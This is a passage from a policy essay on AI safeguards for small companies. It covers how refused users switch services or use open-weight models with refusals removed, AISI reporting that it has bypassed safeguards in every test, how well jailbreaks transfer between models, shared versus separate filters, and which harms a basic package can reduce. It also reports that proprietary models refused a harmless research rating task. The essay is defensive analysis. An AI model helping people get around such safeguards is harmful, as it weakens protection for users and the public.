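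A tenfold improvement at four careful companies barely reduces the risk, while a much smaller improvement at the careless company cuts it by almost three quarters. If the attacker can also run an open-weight model with its refusals removed, the last p is close to 1 for any information that model contains, and the hosted services' safeguards hardly change the result.

FAR.AI's researchers ran into a harmless version of this when they asked models to rate how dangerous their test requests were. Proprietary models often refused, so the researchers used open-weight ones.

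DNA companies have the same problem, since a customer refused by one company can try another. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial providers need to screen orders before the risk falls meaningfully. But a refused DNA customer has usually given a name and delivery address, and each further attempt is another chance for someone to notice. A refused chatbot user can switch services more easily and with less risk of being noticed. AI companies could make repeated attempts riskier by checking who their customers are and warning each other about serious cases, though sharing users' conversations would harm the privacy of many innocent people.

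Certificates mostly avoid this problem because they protect a particular site's visitors. If the clinic encrypts its booking page, its patients benefit even if the bakery next door does nothing. The exception is that browsers trust many certificate sellers, so a criminal who fools the most careless one can get a certificate in another site's name. Aas and colleagues therefore conclude that security improves only when all the sellers do a better job.

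### Imperfect safeguards still stop some people

Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist at AISI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* that AISI has got past safeguards every time it has tested them. He still thinks they are worth having. Getting past them now takes AISI longer where a developer has worked hard on one area, usually biology, and Irving expects that difficulty to reduce the number of people who succeed in practice, or at least to slow them down.

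AISI's experts are much better at breaking safeguards than almost anyone else who might try, so their perfect record doesn't mean that ordinary users succeed. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a chatbot for help with something harmful, and it refuses them all. Perhaps 900 give up. Another 80 try a different service, and half of them succeed. The other 20 know how to run a modified open-weight model and get help from that. So 60 people get help instead of 1,000, a fall of 94%, even though two ways round the safeguard remain open.

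How much that fall reduces harm depends on who the 60 are. If the harm is insulting a classmate, stopping 94% of attempts prevents about 94% of it. If the harm is a biological attack, the 20 people with technical skills may account for most of the danger. But people with those skills need a chatbot's help less than beginners do, so stopping beginners removes much of the extra risk the chatbot creates. Irving is offering a judgement here rather than a measurement, and nobody has good data on how many people give up after a refusal.

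Irving also sees safeguards as a way to gain time for governments to improve cybersecurity and prepare for pandemics, though that works only if somebody uses the time. A more immediate concern for a small company is that developers have concentrated their effort on a few areas. A provider's safeguards may be excellent against biological weapons but much easier to get around on other subjects, so the company shouldn't rely on them there.

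### If many companies share one filter

Companies that install the same free filter all share its mistakes. Irving says that two experts who attack the same model almost never find the same jailbreak, and that most jailbreaks found against a well-defended model don't work on other models, though the general technique often does. Using different filters therefore gives companies some protection that they wouldn't get if they all used the same one.

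Variety has a cost too. Suppose that every filter, whether shared or home-made, has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw.

| | 1,000 different filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of companies with a flaw | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that all 1,000 have one | Practically zero | 5% |
| Chance that at least one has one | Practically 100% | 5% |

A shared filter is worse than separate ones if the main fear is that every school chatbot will fail in the same week, but better if an attacker needs only one weak product, because at least one of a thousand different filters will almost always be weak. A filter that a ten-person company builds for itself is probably more likely to have a flaw than one that specialists maintain, which favours sharing in both cases.

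The other big advantage is that the provider can fix a flaw centrally. In early 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén found that one of Let's Encrypt's methods for checking who controlled a website was unsafe at many web hosts. Let's Encrypt disabled the method immediately, then allowed it only for hosts where it was safe, and later replaced it. Millions of site owners didn't have to discover the problem themselves. Providers can fix hosted AI filters in the same way. In a long joint project with Anthropic and OpenAI, AISI found a series of jailbreaks early enough for the companies to keep improving their classifiers.

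Downloaded guard models don't get such central repairs. Let's Encrypt's certificates expire quickly, which pushes site owners to automate renewal, but an old guard model can keep running for years. A starter kit should check for updates automatically and alert the company when its filter is out of date.

Someone also has to want to fix the flaw. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, describes reporting weaknesses to developers. They listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, set their own deadlines and don't guarantee that they will act. A small nonprofit that maintains a free filter may be more willing to fix flaws but lack the staff. Funders of a shared filter should pay for repairs as well as the first release.

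### Which harms can a basic package reduce?

A basic package here means a provider's built-in filter, one free guard model, limits on what the product can access, and a short set of tests. Its value depends largely on whether the person causing the harm can switch to another product.

| Harm | Could the person go elsewhere? | What the package can plausibly do |
|---|---|---|
| The homework chatbot sends sexual text to a pupil who didn't ask for it | No, the fault is in this product | Prevent most cases |
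| Someone tricks the clinic's chatbot into revealing a patient's appointment | No, the clinic has the records | Prevent nearly all cases, mainly through access limits |
| A pupil asks how to make a smoke bomb | Yes, easily | Stop some who are only curious |
| A user uploads a known abuse image | Yes | Block and report it, if the package includes image matching |
| A criminal wants help writing fraudulent emails | Yes | Add a little delay |
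| A skilled person wants help with a biological weapon | Yes, including open-weight models | Very little |
| Someone removes the refusals from a model the company has published | There is no need to | Nothing |

The package works best against the harms in the first two rows. The homework company's pupils benefit from its filter even if some competitors don't install one, and the clinic can protect its records whatever other clinics do. These are also the harms an ordinary small company is most likely to cause.

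In the last two rows, the main routes would stay open even if every deployer used the package perfectly. The measures that could help are up to developers and DNA companies. Developers can filter training data, although someone with the right data can undo that. DNA companies can screen orders, and someone who gets dangerous advice from the weakest chatbot may still need one of those companies to make the DNA.
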